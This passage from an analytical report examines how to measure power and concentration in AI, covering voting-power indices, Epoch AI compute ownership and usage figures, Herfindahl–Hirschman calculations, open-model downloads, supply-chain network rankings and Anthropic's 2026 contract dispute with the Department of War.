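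A side with ten times its rival's resources is less likely to win an indecisive contest (m = 0.5) than a side with twice its rival's resources is to win a decisive one (m = 2). Resource shares are therefore of little use for predicting who will win unless m is also known.

We can estimate m from past results, because the odds of winning equal (a / b)^m. If sides with a three-to-one advantage had won 60 contests out of 100, the odds would be 1.5, and m would be ln 1.5 / ln 3, or about 0.37. Carroll and Kenkel's results for military disputes correspond roughly to an m close to zero when a and b are CINC scores. That could mean that such disputes are unpredictable, or that CINC is a poor measure of a and b. Their own score predicts outcomes better from the same data, which suggests that CINC is at least part of the problem.

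The choice of resource measure affects the odds even when every measure puts the same side ahead. The rich country in the earlier example leads by 11 to 1 on Beckley's measure and by 1.45 to 1 on surplus domestic product. With m = 1, the first lead gives it a 92 per cent chance of winning and the second gives it 59 per cent.

The formula also shows when pooling is worthwhile. In the earlier market of four firms with 40, 30, 20 and 10 per cent, if m is 0.5, the leader has a 54 per cent chance against its nearest rival and a 45 per cent chance if the three smaller firms combine. If m is 2, its chance falls from 64 to 31 per cent. An alliance thus changes the leader's chance far more in a decisive contest, such as an auction for a scarce batch of chips, than in an indecisive one. The calculation assumes that the three firms lose nothing by combining and contribute everything they have.

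Will enters the formula through that last assumption, because a and b are the resources each side commits to the contest, which can be much less than what it owns. Suppose the stronger side has 300 units and the weaker one 100. The stronger side has other concerns and commits a fifth of its resources, or 60 units, while the weaker is fighting for its survival and commits 90. With m = 1, the stronger side now has a 40 per cent chance of winning. This describes Vietnam neatly, but Baldwin's objection applies if one fills in the fractions after the war is over. To make a prediction, one has to estimate each side's commitment beforehand, from something like how much it would lose if defeated.

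### Votes that never count

Formal rules sometimes determine how resources count in a contest, as when countries vote in a council or shareholders vote on a merger. Because these rules are written down, one can work out whose votes could be decisive instead of guessing.

Życzkowski and Słomczyński (2004), in *Voting in the European Union*, begin with a parliament of four parties that hold 42, 24, 20 and 14 per cent of the seats and decide by simple majority. The largest party can win with any one of the others, and the other three can win together, so a party with 24 per cent has no more influence than one with 14. If the second party breaks up and its members join the rest, the new shares are 54, 26 and 20 per cent. The party that had 20 per cent now has 26 but no influence, because the largest party can pass whatever it likes alone.

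The standard way to measure this is to count swings. A voter has a swing when a group of supporters wins with that voter and would lose without it. A voter's share of all swings is its Banzhaf index, named after the American lawyer John Banzhaf, who published the method in 1965. The British psychiatrist Lionel Penrose had worked out the same idea in 1946 while thinking about votes in the United Nations, but few people noticed.

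The most famous application is to the Council of Ministers of the European Economic Community (EEC), the forerunner of the European Union. From 1958 to 1972, France, Germany and Italy had four votes each, Belgium and the Netherlands two each, and Luxembourg one. A proposal needed 12 of the 17 votes. Luxembourg appeared to do very well, with a quarter of Germany's votes but about one two-hundredth of its population.

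Leave Luxembourg aside for a moment. The other five countries can form seven winning groups:

| Supporters | Number of such groups | Votes | Who has a swing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three large | 1 | 12 | All three large |
| Three large, one middle | 2 | 14 | All three large |
| Three large, two middle | 1 | 16 | Nobody |
| Two large, two middle | 3 | 12 | All four |

Each large country has a swing in the first group, in both groups of the second kind and in two of the three groups of the last kind, which makes 5. Each middle country has a swing only in the three groups of the last kind, which makes 3. Now let Luxembourg vote. Its single vote could matter only if the others had exactly 11, and they never can, because their votes are all even numbers. It has no swings at all. (Counting every group once with Luxembourg and once without doubles the other figures to 10 and 6, as in Życzkowski and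 Słomczyński's own table, and leaves the shares the same.)

There are 21 swings, so each large country has 5 / 21, or 24 per cent, of the power, and each middle one has 3 / 21, or 14 per cent. *Power Indices and minimal winning Coalitions* (2008) shows the same pattern by listing the four groups that need every member to win. These are the three large countries together, and each pair of large countries with both Belgium and the Netherlands, so Luxembourg belongs to none of them.

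The Shapley–Shubik index is slightly different. It supposes that countries join a proposal one at a time in random order, and measures how often each country's votes bring the total to at least 12. Each large country gets 23 per cent and each middle one 15 per cent, while Luxembourg gets zero under either index.

A country's voting power depends on the decision rule as well as its share of the votes. If the Council had needed 11 votes instead of 12, with the same weights, each large country would have had 12 swings, and each middle one and Luxembourg would have had 6. Luxembourg, with one vote, would then have had as much power as a country with two. When the Council was not acting on a proposal from the Commission, the treaty required the 12 votes to come from at least four countries, so Luxembourg could be decisive in one case, when only the three large countries supported a proposal. On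 matters that required unanimity, Luxembourg could stop a decision as easily as Germany could. During the same years, Luxembourg had no power on some questions and a full veto on others, and its population and wealth do not explain the difference.

Similar effects could occur today. The EU Council now usually requires 55 per cent of the member states, representing 65 per cent of the population, to pass a proposal. In *The impact of the European Union's enlargement with the Western Balkans*, Kovács, Petróczy and Pásztor (2025) calculated that if six Balkan countries joined, the smallest present members would gain power, even though each one's share of the population and of the votes would fall. If Ukraine, Moldova and Georgia then joined too, every present member would have less power than it has now.

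Power indices treat every combination of voters as equally likely, which is a serious limitation because real governments have allies and voting habits. If France and Germany always vote together, the other countries' chances of deciding an outcome change, but the index does not reflect this unless the partnership is built into the calculation. Życzkowski and Słomczyński state that they measure potential power, not its actual use. Luxembourg's score of zero is more robust than the other figures because, under the ordinary rule, no pattern of alliances could have made its vote matter.

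The same arithmetic would apply to countries that pooled their chips and gave each member votes in proportion to its contribution. With contributions of 40, 30, 20 and 10 per cent and a simple majority, the four would have 5, 3, 3 and 1 swings. The member that put in 30 per cent would have no more say than the one that put in 20.

### Reading a share of AI resources

Analysts have begun to apply resource counting to AI. *AI Sovereignty* (Clancy and Naugle, 2026), for instance, proposes measuring a country's power in AI by its total computing capacity and the number of advanced models it has. Predicting who would prevail in a given dispute from such a measure first requires specifying the purpose, since a country with the most compute may be well placed to train a model but badly placed to make another country adopt its safety rules. It also requires knowing who decides the outcome and by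 what rule. If nobody decides by rule, the prediction depends on how decisive the contest is and how much of its capacity each side would commit. For example, a cloud company that has rented most of its chips to customers on long contracts can use only the remainder in a race to train a new model, however large its share of the world total.

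## How concentrated are compute, data and model access in 2026?

Compute is the only AI resource whose worldwide distribution analysts have tried to estimate. Most of the current figures come from Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks chips, data centres and models. Companies rarely publish how many AI chips they own, so Epoch AI starts with sellers' sales and works out who bought the chips.

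### From chip sales to owners

Nvidia, the largest seller, told investors that its top five customers accounted for slightly over half of its data-centre revenue in the quarter ending January 2026. Financial analysts estimate what each customer spent, and Epoch AI reconciles their estimates with Nvidia's statements and the customers' own capital spending. It estimates that Microsoft accounted for about 21 per cent of Nvidia's data-centre revenue in 2025, Meta for about 13 per cent, and Amazon and Google for about 9 per cent each. Epoch AI credits Google's in-house chips (TPUs) to Google, Amazon's Trainium chips to Amazon, and all of Huawei's AI chips to Chinese customers. It then runs the calculation many times with different plausible inputs and publishes the median and the range covering the middle 90 per cent of results.

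Epoch AI converts chips into H100-equivalents by dividing each chip's peak number of 8-bit operations per second by the H100's. Google's seventh-generation TPU can perform about 2.3 times as many as an H100, so a million of these TPUs count as about 2.3 million H100-equivalents.

Peak arithmetic is only part of what makes a chip useful. Epoch AI considers the conversion most accurate for training models, where arithmetic is usually the bottleneck. During inference, when a model answers requests, memory and the connections between chips often matter more. In November 2026, Epoch AI therefore introduced a second measure, which estimates how many requests a chip can serve at once when the model works as an AI agent. By this measure, world capacity grew 4.6-fold in the year to mid-2026, as Li reported in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, while peak arithmetic grew only 2.6-fold.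 Nvidia's Blackwell chips provided about 73 per cent of the inference capacity but only 50 per cent of the peak arithmetic, according to *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026), an article on the Russian technology site iXBT. The new measure is also rough, since the newest Blackwell system ran a real model, Kimi K3, at about half the predicted speed.

A company's share of compute can change a good deal with the choice of unit. Google owned about 5 million of the world's 20 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, and almost 4 million of those were TPUs. In a task where a TPU did only half the work its rating implies, Google's share would fall from 25 per cent to 17 per cent (3 million out of 18 million).

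### Who owns the chips

Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71 per cent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63 per cent in early 2024, according to Epoch AI. An Epoch AI newsletter put the rise at about 60 per cent to about two-thirds, so a difference of a few points means little. In Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026), Google has the largest share, at about 25 per cent, and all Chinese companies together have just over 5 per cent. Meta owned about 2.3 million H100-equivalents, or 11 per cent.

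These figures are enough to estimate the Herfindahl–Hirschman index. Google and Meta account for 36 of the hyperscalers' 71 points, leaving 35 for Microsoft, Amazon and Oracle. Based on their purchases from Nvidia and Amazon's own chips, Microsoft probably has about 16 of these, Amazon 13 and Oracle 6.

| Owner | Share (%) | Share squared |
|---|---|---|
| Google | 25 | 625 |
| Microsoft | 16 | 256 |
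| Amazon | 13 | 169 |
| Meta | 11 | 121 |
| Oracle | 6 | 36 |
| Chinese companies, as one owner | 5 | 25 |
| xAI | 3 | 9 |
| Everyone else | 21 | 0 to 441 |

The named owners contribute 1,241 to the index. If ten companies split the remaining 21 per cent evenly, the index would be about 1,285. Dividing the 35 points less evenly, as 20, 10 and 5, would add another 64. The index by owner is therefore roughly 1,250 to 1,350, equivalent to between seven and eight equal-sized owners. Under the 2023 US Merger Guidelines, a market is highly concentrated above 1,800. Compute would stay below that threshold even if one unknown company held the whole 21 per cent, which would bring the index to 1,682.

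A customer cannot ordinarily rent chips from all seven or eight owners. Meta has no cloud business, and Google uses about half of its AI compute itself and devotes the other half to its cloud division. Cloud market shares are a better guide to how concentrated suppliers are, although that market covers much more than AI. According to Computer Weekly's *Hyperscaler datacentres set to dominate by 2031*, Amazon had 29 per cent of the cloud market in the third quarter of 2025, Microsoft 20 per cent and Google 13 per cent. Google, the largest owner of AI chips, was thus the third-largest cloud seller. These three shares contribute 1,410 to the market's HHI, and the many smaller sellers add little.

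### Who uses them

The companies that own AI hardware are not always the ones that use it. Some of the best-known AI developers, including OpenAI and Anthropic, rent nearly all of the hardware they use. Google DeepMind's parent company owns a great many chips but rents out many of them or uses them for purposes other than DeepMind's work (Epoch AI, 2026).

Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates how much compute five frontier labs, the developers of the most capable models, used for research, training and serving customers in December 2025. The last column divides the median by about 16 million, Epoch AI's rough estimate of the H100-equivalents then running. Fewer were running than the 20 million sold because installing chips takes time.

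| Lab | Median (H100-equivalents) | 90% range | Share of running compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1,743,000 | 1,251,000–2,185,000 | 11% |
| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 | 1,008,000–2,549,000 | 10% |
| Anthropic | 1,190,000 | 842,000–1,717,000 | 7% |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 996,000 | 606,000–1,638,000 | 6% |
| SpaceXAI | 615,000 | 551,000–700,000 | 4% |

The ranges for OpenAI and Google DeepMind overlap so much that either could have ranked first. The OpenAI figure starts from the company's statement that its data centres could draw 1.9 gigawatts of electricity at the end of 2025, up from 0.2 gigawatts two years earlier. Epoch AI has to guess how Google and Meta divide their chips between their AI labs and their other businesses, such as advertising.

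What counts as a lab's "use" of compute is also uncertain. Microsoft runs OpenAI's models on its own servers for its cloud customers, and OpenAI receives some of the revenue but does not control the machines. Counting this compute as OpenAI's would add about 25 per cent to its total, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026).

Together the five labs used about 38 per cent of running compute, and their squared shares add up to only about 330. Even if the other 62 per cent went to users with 10 per cent each, the HHI would be about 930, well below the HHI by owner. If we treat the five labs as the whole market, OpenAI has 28 per cent, Google DeepMind 26, Anthropic 19, Meta 16 and SpaceXAI 10, and the HHI is about 2,200. The second calculation suits the question of who can train the most capable models, though it overstates concentration by leaving out Chinese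 labs and the in-house teams at Microsoft and Amazon.

### Which countries have them

Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates that about 72 per cent of the AI compute supplied since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10 per cent in China. The estimate uses customs records and domestic production figures, including those for chips made in China. The other 18 per cent is roughly the stock that the remaining countries would start with if they tried to pool their compute. The United States contributes 72², or 5,184, to the HHI and China contributes 100. No other country has more than China, so the rest together add at most 164. The HHI by country is therefore between 5,284 and about 5,450, equivalent to fewer than two equal-sized countries.

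Chinese companies own 5 per cent of AI compute in one estimate, while China has 10 per cent in the other. Much of the difference may be smuggling, which the ownership estimate excludes. Epoch AI separately estimates that smugglers brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China through 2025, with a median of 660,000. Adding the median to the roughly one million in the ownership estimate brings China's share close to 9 per cent. Some of the evidence of smuggling comes from mismatched trade records. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, but Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China.

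These figures exclude computers outside China that Chinese companies rent through the cloud, which US export controls generally allow, as Epoch AI notes. Chinese companies can therefore use more compute than the country holds. Federal Reserve staff (2026) treat the Chinese numbers in Epoch AI's separate data on large AI clusters as lower bounds, because little information about China's computing infrastructure is public.

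Counting by territory and counting by company headquarters can also give different results for smaller countries. Liu and Turobov (2026), in *AI supply chain country report*, divided the AI supply chain into 137 elements and recorded which ones each country's companies and territory are linked to. Swiss companies are linked to nine elements and Swiss territory to only one, while Vietnamese companies are linked to one and Vietnamese territory to four. They add that neither link by itself shows that a government controls the activity. A government can more easily inspect or tax a data centre on its territory, while the owner's home government may be able to restrict what the owner does abroad.

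### One stock of chips, several answers

The same chips therefore produce very different measures of concentration, and they can also be counted by designer or manufacturer. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026) reports that Nvidia designed over 66 per cent of the world's AI compute and that Google's TPUs make up almost 20 per cent. The Taiwanese company TSMC manufactures nearly all leading AI chips.

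| Compute counted by | Largest holder | HHI |
|---|---|---|
| User, all uses | OpenAI, 11% | about 330 to 930 |
| Owner | Google, 25% | about 1,250 to 1,350 |
| User, five frontier labs only | OpenAI, 28% | about 2,200 |
| Chip designer | Nvidia, over 66% | about 4,900 |
| Country | United States, 72% | about 5,300 to 5,450 |
| Manufacturer | TSMC, nearly all | above 9,000 if TSMC makes 95% or more |

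Compute looks spread out in the first row and nearly monopolised in the last. Both figures are sound, and which row is relevant depends on who might refuse what to whom. A start-up negotiating the price of rented chips is affected by concentration among owners. A government worried that Washington might stop exports is concerned with concentration by country, and its risk is the same whether American compute belongs to one company or to fifty. The last row matters to everyone if an earthquake or a war stops production in Taiwan, though the chips already installed would go on working.

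The rows overlap. Google appears as a designer, an owner and, through DeepMind, a user, so adding or averaging the rows would count some of the same advantage more than once.

### What has changed since December 2025

The ownership figures stop at the end of 2025 because Epoch AI had not finished the data for the first quarter of 2026. Buyers had received about 12 million H100-equivalents by mid-2025. Growth of 2.6-fold over the next year implies about 31 million by mid-2026, so the ownership estimates leave out about a third of the chips sold by then.

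That need not change the shares much. If the hyperscalers bought only 60 per cent of the additional 11 million, their share of the total would fall from 71 to about 67 per cent. If they bought 80 per cent, it would rise to about 74. There is some evidence for each direction. Nvidia reported that sales to its other customers grew faster than sales to the hyperscalers in the quarter ending January 2026. Epoch AI's *AI chips* lists an estimate that Broadcom, which supplies Google's TPUs, shipped 2 million H100-equivalents of them in the third quarter of 2026, double the quarter before. Some of these may not belong to Google, because Broadcom planned to begin selling TPUs directly to customers such as Anthropic.

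Totals are also less certain for 2026. Liang (2026), in *US dominates world's largest AI data centers as China places three in global top 60*, reported Epoch AI's July count of more than 60 very large data centres, some still under construction. Together they represent about 12 million H100-equivalents, which Liang puts at about 27 per cent of the world's deployed compute. These figures imply a world total of about 44 million, far more than sales suggest. The most likely explanation is that the 12 million includes unfinished sites and the 27 per cent does not.

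Control over compute is probably shifting towards the two largest independent labs faster than ownership is. OpenAI roughly quadrupled its compute in both 2024 and 2025, while the world total tripled in 2025. Epoch AI calculated that if OpenAI and Anthropic together began with 20 per cent of running compute and kept growing a third faster than everyone else, their share would double in two and a half years and reach about 80 per cent within five. This is only an illustration, because the growth would require enormous spending, but the two labs have been moving in that direction. In 2026 Anthropic agreed to rent all of Colossus 1, a data centre with about 300,000 H100-equivalents that belongs to its competitor xAI, now part of SpaceX.

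### Data

No comparable estimates seem to exist for data, and it isn't clear what they would count. Suppose two developers each hold 100 units of text. If both collected it all from the public web, neither has an advantage, and any third developer can collect it too. Now suppose ten of the first developer's units are conversations with its own customers, which nobody else can obtain. Measured by volume, each developer has half the data in both cases, so the HHI is 5,000. If we count only exclusive data, the first developer has all of it in the second case and the HHI is 10,000, even if those ten units barely improve its model.

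User numbers are a rough guide to which developers can gather exclusive data. OpenAI serves about one billion people, and where its terms and the users' settings allow training on conversations, it collects text that its competitors lack. But many people use several services, and some conversations contain nothing new to the developer.

Analysts can also count announced licensing deals between AI developers and publishers, but the price and the amount of text often stay private. A licence gives little advantage if the publisher sells the same archive to other developers. Proprietary records, such as a hospital's scans or a bank's transactions, have clear owners and can be counted exactly. But their usefulness for training depends on the task, and they have no common unit like the H100-equivalent, which is used to compare different chips.

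Google and Meta are unusual because their search, advertising and social media services record what people look at and choose. Both companies already train large models on this behaviour to decide what to recommend, and both are among the four largest owners of AI compute. Dahl called this overlap of advantages cumulative inequality. It is hard to tell how far it extends without a ranking of who holds the most useful data.

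Outsiders also know less about the data used to train the models people download. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (Longpre, Akiki and colleagues, 2025) studied a sample of popular models on Hugging Face, the main website for sharing them. In 2022, models whose developers had described their training data and made it available accounted for 79 per cent of downloads. By 2025 their share had fallen to 39 per cent, while the share for models with undisclosed data had risen from about 10 to 43 per cent. Developers who share models on Hugging Face publish the most, so estimates of what other developers hold would have to rest on even less information.

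### Four levels of model access

A model can be unreleased, restricted, paid or open-weight, and each level leaves its users with a different degree of dependence.

| Level | Who can use the model | What the developer can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Unreleased | The developer's own staff | Decide everything |
| Restricted | Outsiders the developer has chosen, such as testers or selected customers | Choose, limit or remove users |
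| Paid | Almost anyone who accepts the price and rules | Raise the price, change the model or close an account |
| Open-weight | Anyone with suitable hardware | Set licence conditions, but not take back copies |

Unreleased models are the hardest to measure because only the developer can test them. Restricted models are a little easier because the outsiders given access may publish results. Researchers can regularly compare paid models with open-weight ones. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) found that since January 2026 the best open-weight models have trailed the best closed models by about four months, a slightly wider gap than in October 2025.

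For many customers, four months is a small difference. A company that sorts invoices could switch to an open-weight model if its supplier doubled the price, which in Emerson's terms makes it less dependent on the supplier. But a company that must defend its network against attackers who have the newest model can't easily wait four months. The comparison also understates the lead of any developer that keeps a stronger model to itself, because it can't include unreleased models.

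### Whose open models do people download?

Longpre and colleagues obtained Hugging Face's complete download records from June 2020 to August 2025, covering 851,000 models and 2.2 billion downloads. Raw counts are misleading because some software automatically downloads old models that nobody really uses, so they counted each user at most once a day per model and, for their main results, only downloads within a year of the model's creation.

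Before late 2022, Google, Meta and OpenAI together accounted for 40 to 60 per cent of downloads. Their share then fell sharply as volunteers and unaffiliated users began adapting image generators. Between August 2024 and August 2025, the largest shares belonged to lmstudio-community, with 16.4 per cent, and the Chinese developer DeepSeek, with 9.6 per cent. The squares of the ten largest shares add up to about 460. The remaining developers had at most 2.2 per cent each and could add only about 100, so the index by developer was between 460 and 570, less than half the index for compute by owner.

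The low figure depends partly on who is credited with each download. Lmstudio-community mostly repackages other developers' models so that they run on ordinary computers. It and two similar groups accounted for more than 22 per cent of recent downloads. Crediting the original developers instead would move some of this share back to a few companies. DeepSeek and Qwen, another Chinese family of models, already had 14 per cent under their own names. Longpre and colleagues also found that concentration began rising again in 2025.

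Chinese developers had 17.1 per cent of recent model downloads and American developers 15.8 per cent, the first time China had led. But 57.6 per cent of downloads were of models from unaffiliated users or international online groups, which have no country listed in the data. Excluding those, China had about 40 per cent and the United States 37. The records end in August 2025, so they do not show whether China's lead has grown since.

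Downloads track only open models, which account for a small share of AI use. Longpre and colleagues cite research finding that closed models account for 80 per cent of usage and 95 per cent of revenue. Many downloaded models are also far from the frontier. In 2025 the mean downloaded model had about 20 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers a model learns in training, but the median had only 406 million. By contrast, Kimi K2, a popular Chinese open-weight model, has a trillion. Stored at one byte each, its parameters fill a terabyte, more than the combined memory of twelve H100 chips. Anyone may copy the model, but a person without enough hardware to run it has to rent the hardware, most likely from a cloud company.

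## Can AI resource shares be turned into a measure of power?

Google owns about a quarter of the world's AI compute, but that figure doesn't show whom Google can influence, or on which issues. Finding that out requires studying the relations between actors as well as their holdings. Two groups of researchers have tried to do this for AI. The first designed an index to describe each actor's power over every other actor, and the second mapped who supplies whom in the industry.

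### Power recorded pair by pair

In *The AI Power Disparity Index*, Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues (2025) start from Dahl's idea that power is a relation between two actors. They therefore think it futile to give a company one number for its total power over everybody, and propose recording six things for each pair of actors instead. The last column of the table is an invented example.

| Entry | What it records | A cloud company (A) and a start-up (B) |
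|---|---|---|
| Bases | What A can draw on | The chips that the start-up rents |
| Means | How A uses it | A discount for using A's own design of chip |
| Scope | Which of B's actions A can affect | The start-up's choice of chip |
| Degree | How far A changes the probability of that action | From 0.2 to 0.7, so 0.5 |
| Cost to A | What the attempt costs A | Revenue lost through the discount |
| Cost to B | What complying costs B | Rewriting software for the new chips |

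Dahl called this degree M. The economist John Harsanyi argued in 1962 that any measure of power should also include costs, since someone who can get his way only at great cost has less power than someone who can do so at little cost.

Kim and colleagues start with four groups: academia, civil society, the technology sector and government. Each can have power over each of the other three, which makes 12 lists of six entries each, or 72 entries. They mention splitting the technology sector into ten companies, which would make 13 actors, 156 lists and 936 entries. Many entries would also need more than one indicator.

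To choose the indicators, they recommend the Delphi method, in which a panel of experts answers questions anonymously over several rounds. The panel would first discuss whether the index makes sense. In later rounds, the experts would propose indicators, read a summary of everyone's answers and revise their own until the answers stopped changing. Anonymity matters because a campaigner might hesitate to contradict a well-known researcher from a large company.

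Stable answers show that the experts agree, but they may all be wrong. The experts would also come from the groups whose power the index describes. A company that fears regulation has a reason to prefer indicators that make it look weak, while a campaign group has a reason to prefer indicators that make the company look powerful. Dahl raised a similar objection to Floyd Hunter's study of Atlanta.

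Kim and colleagues designed the index but did not compute it. They had not yet held the survey rounds when the paper appeared in conference proceedings in October 2025, and they seem to have published no scores since. Even completed lists would not rank the actors. A cloud company may strongly affect a minor choice made by a thousand start-ups, while a ministry weakly affects one company's most important decision. To compare their power, the experts would have to invent weights, as the makers of CINC did for its six resources.

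*Measuring What Matters* (2025) introduces an AI Pluralism Index that leaves resources out and instead scores AI companies on whether the people their systems affect can influence the systems' goals, safeguards and use. This is close to Dahl's question in New Haven about who could propose or block a policy. But a company that owned most of the world's chips could still score well if it consulted people properly.

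### A map built from public documents

Cen, Gailmard and colleagues (2026) collected data for *Mapping the AI Supply Chain*, starting with 36 developers of large AI models, including OpenAI, Nvidia and Huawei. For every month from November 2022 to October 2026, they searched Google for each developer's partnerships, deals and investments. A language model then read more than 13,000 documents and recorded each relation it found between two organisations, such as who supplied, funded or regulated whom. After merging duplicate names and dropping organisations that appeared fewer than three times, they had 4,520 actors and 37,472 ties. A tie of a given kind between two organisations counts once a month, however many articles report it.

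The language model seems to have read the documents accurately. Cen and colleagues checked 50 of its records by hand and confirmed every detail they checked in 45. They could not verify four, mostly because the source was no longer available. The remaining record described a deal as proposed when the two sides had already made it.

They then measured how evenly companies share the established ties:

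| Kind of tie | Companies | Gini | Effective number |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 3,677 | 0.835 | 51.0 |
| Investment | 2,020 | 0.780 | 83.1 |
| Supply of goods and services | 1,705 | 0.831 | 39.7 |
| Compute and hardware | 740 | 0.881 | 18.4 |
| Data | 559 | 0.764 | 38.2 |
| Models | 1,204 | 0.873 | 27.6 |

Compute and hardware are the most concentrated kind by either measure. Still, an effective number of 18.4 is high compared with seven to eight for ownership of compute and about two for chip design, because each tie counts the same whatever its size. If Nvidia sells $50 billion of chips to one cloud company, and a small supplier sells $1 million of cables to each of five companies, the small supplier has five ties and Nvidia has one. Cen and colleagues acknowledge that weighting the companies by revenue would probably show more concentration.

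The data row is a rare attempt to measure how concentrated data is, but it counts publicised data deals and leaves out what companies collect themselves. A search company that never sells its users' records could hold more useful data than all the companies in the row, yet have hardly any ties.

Cen and colleagues conclude that concentration has been rising, but the map doesn't clearly show that the largest companies are gaining on the rest. The Gini and the share of ties held by the top tenth of companies have both trended upward, although they fell during 2023. The effective number has also trended upward, which suggests that concentration is falling. All three can rise together when many small companies join the edge of the network, because the newcomers raise the Gini without giving the leaders a larger share.

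### Five rankings of the same network

Which organisation comes first depends on what one counts:

| Measure | What earns a high score | First | Second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Degree | Having many ties | Google, 1,345 | Nvidia, 1,163 |
| Betweenness | Lying on the shortest route between other actors | Google, 0.163 | Nvidia, 0.120 |
| PageRank | Ties from actors that are themselves well connected | OpenAI, 0.051 | Nvidia, 0.044 |
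| Two-step reach | Having many customers, who have many customers | Nvidia, 1,817 | Google, 1,773 |
| SpringRank | Supplying others more than others supply you | TSMC, 1.60 | Groq, 1.41 |

The first four rows cover most kinds of tie, and the last covers supply alone. In two steps, Nvidia reaches only 2 per cent more organisations than Google does, and Mistral AI, a much smaller French developer, reaches four-fifths as many as Nvidia.

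SpringRank treats each supply relation as a spring that pulls the supplier one step above its customer, and it places organisations at the heights that stretch the springs least. Suppose TSMC supplies Nvidia, Nvidia supplies a cloud company, and the cloud company supplies a bank. The four would stand at 3, 2, 1 and 0. But a supplier's height doesn't show how much its customers depend on it. Crusoe and GMI Cloud, which rent out computing capacity, come third and fourth in the real ranking, yet their customers can usually go elsewhere, while few chip designers have an alternative to TSMC.

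Cen and colleagues also looked for chokepoints, suppliers that others cannot do without or quickly replace. They grouped actors that deal mostly with one another into clusters, then counted each actor's partners outside its own cluster. In compute and hardware, Nvidia has 165 such partners, AMD has 48 and TSMC has 27, which puts TSMC eighth. TSMC's count is low because it sells to a few large customers, but Nvidia and AMD would both run short of chips if it stopped production.

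Where the search starts also affects which companies look important. The fifteen companies with the most ties were all among the 36 that Cen and colleagues started with. Snowflake, a data-management company on that list, ranks eighth. Oracle was not on the list and doesn't make the top fifteen, although it is one of the five hyperscalers.

The rankings are least useful for measuring the power of governments. US federal agencies score −0.70 on SpringRank and the US military −0.67, both near the bottom, because they appear in the supply network mainly as customers. But the federal government can regulate every American company ranked above them. Cen and colleagues recorded regulatory ties, such as the British competition authority's 2025 decision to give Google "strategic market status" in search, which allows stricter rules, but left them out of the rankings. Adding them would only partly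 solve the problem, since a binding order would then count as much as a software subscription.

### Developers that rent their compute

Because OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all their compute, a ranking by ownership would put them near the bottom, while a ranking by use puts them first and third among the frontier labs. Neither ranking shows how easily someone could take that compute away. Three invented developers, each using 100 units, illustrate the gap:

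| Developer | Units owned | Units used | Units lost if its largest landlord withdraws |
|---|---|---|---|
| A owns all its chips | 100 | 100 | 0 |
| B rents from one company | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| C rents 40, 30 and 30 from three companies | 0 | 100 | 40 |

All three are equal by use, and B and C are also equal by ownership, although B could lose everything at once. The last column comes closest to Emerson's idea of dependence, but one would still have to subtract whatever the developer could quickly rent elsewhere. A also depends on a chip supplier whenever it wants to grow.

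Microsoft may also depend on OpenAI. In October 2025 OpenAI committed to buying another $250 billion of services from Azure, Microsoft's cloud. If Microsoft builds data centres for that order, it needs OpenAI to keep paying. OpenAI has also found other partners, and by April 2026 one report that Cen and colleagues collected described its relation with Microsoft as "transactional, not exclusive". Microsoft keeps access to OpenAI's technology until 2032. Most of this can't be inferred from the fact that OpenAI rents its chips.

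Anthropic's position is more complicated because Google supplies it, invests in it and competes with it. Cen and colleagues found public reports of a tie between the two companies in 44 of the 48 months, with reports of Google as an investor in 40 months and of a supply relation in 34. The investment gives Google some influence over Anthropic, but it also makes cutting Anthropic off more expensive, since Google would lose money on its own shares. In Kim and colleagues' list, this loss belongs under the cost to A, here Google, and a count of chips does not include it.

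### Anthropic and the Department of War

A dispute in 2026 tested Anthropic's power against a government. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), US defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude, Anthropic's AI model, since 2024. In July 2025 the Department of War, as the Trump administration calls the Department of Defense, awarded Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. That autumn the Department asked Anthropic to remove its restrictions and permit "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of them but kept its restrictions on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. Both were only contract terms, and Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing them.

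On 24 February 2026 the Secretary of War, Pete Hegseth, gave Anthropic three days to accept the Department's terms. If it refused, he would declare it a supply-chain risk and stop it working with the Department, the Department's partners or any other agency, or the Department might instead use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without the restrictions. The court pointed out that the first threat implied Anthropic was a danger to national security and the second implied it was essential to it. Anthropic refused. On 27 February President Trump told every federal agency to stop using its products, and Hegseth barred defence contractors from doing any business with it.

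The resource measures would not have predicted much of this. Neither side was a large owner of AI chips. In Cen and colleagues' ranking of who supplies models to whom, Anthropic scored 0.68 and the US military −0.51, which makes Anthropic look like the stronger side. The Department's main resource was its legal authority over who may sell to it, which neither compute shares nor the supply rankings include.

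Kim and colleagues' list describes the dispute better:

| Entry | The Department's power over Anthropic | Anthropic's power over the Department |
|---|---|---|
| Bases | Authority over suppliers; a contract worth up to $200 million | A model that Hegseth said had "exquisite capabilities" |
| Means | Threats, then the supply-chain designation | Refusing to sign |
| Scope | Anthropic's terms of use and its sales to contractors | The Department's use of Claude |
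| Degree | Anthropic dropped most restrictions and kept two | The Department gave up Claude instead of accepting the two |
| Cost to the side using its power | Replacing Claude; two lawsuits | Lost contracts |
| Cost to the other side of complying | Giving up limits that Anthropic considered essential | Letting a supplier rule out two uses |

On Dahl's measure, the Department had considerable power over most of Anthropic's restrictions, assuming that Anthropic would otherwise have kept them. It had almost none over the last two, but Anthropic could not make the Department accept those either, so the question of who had more power has no single answer.

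The list also shows why the contract's size is a poor guide to the pressure on Anthropic. The contract was worth at most $200 million. But the Department could also tell other companies what to buy, and Anthropic presented evidence that it might lose contracts worth hundreds of millions or even billions of dollars, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

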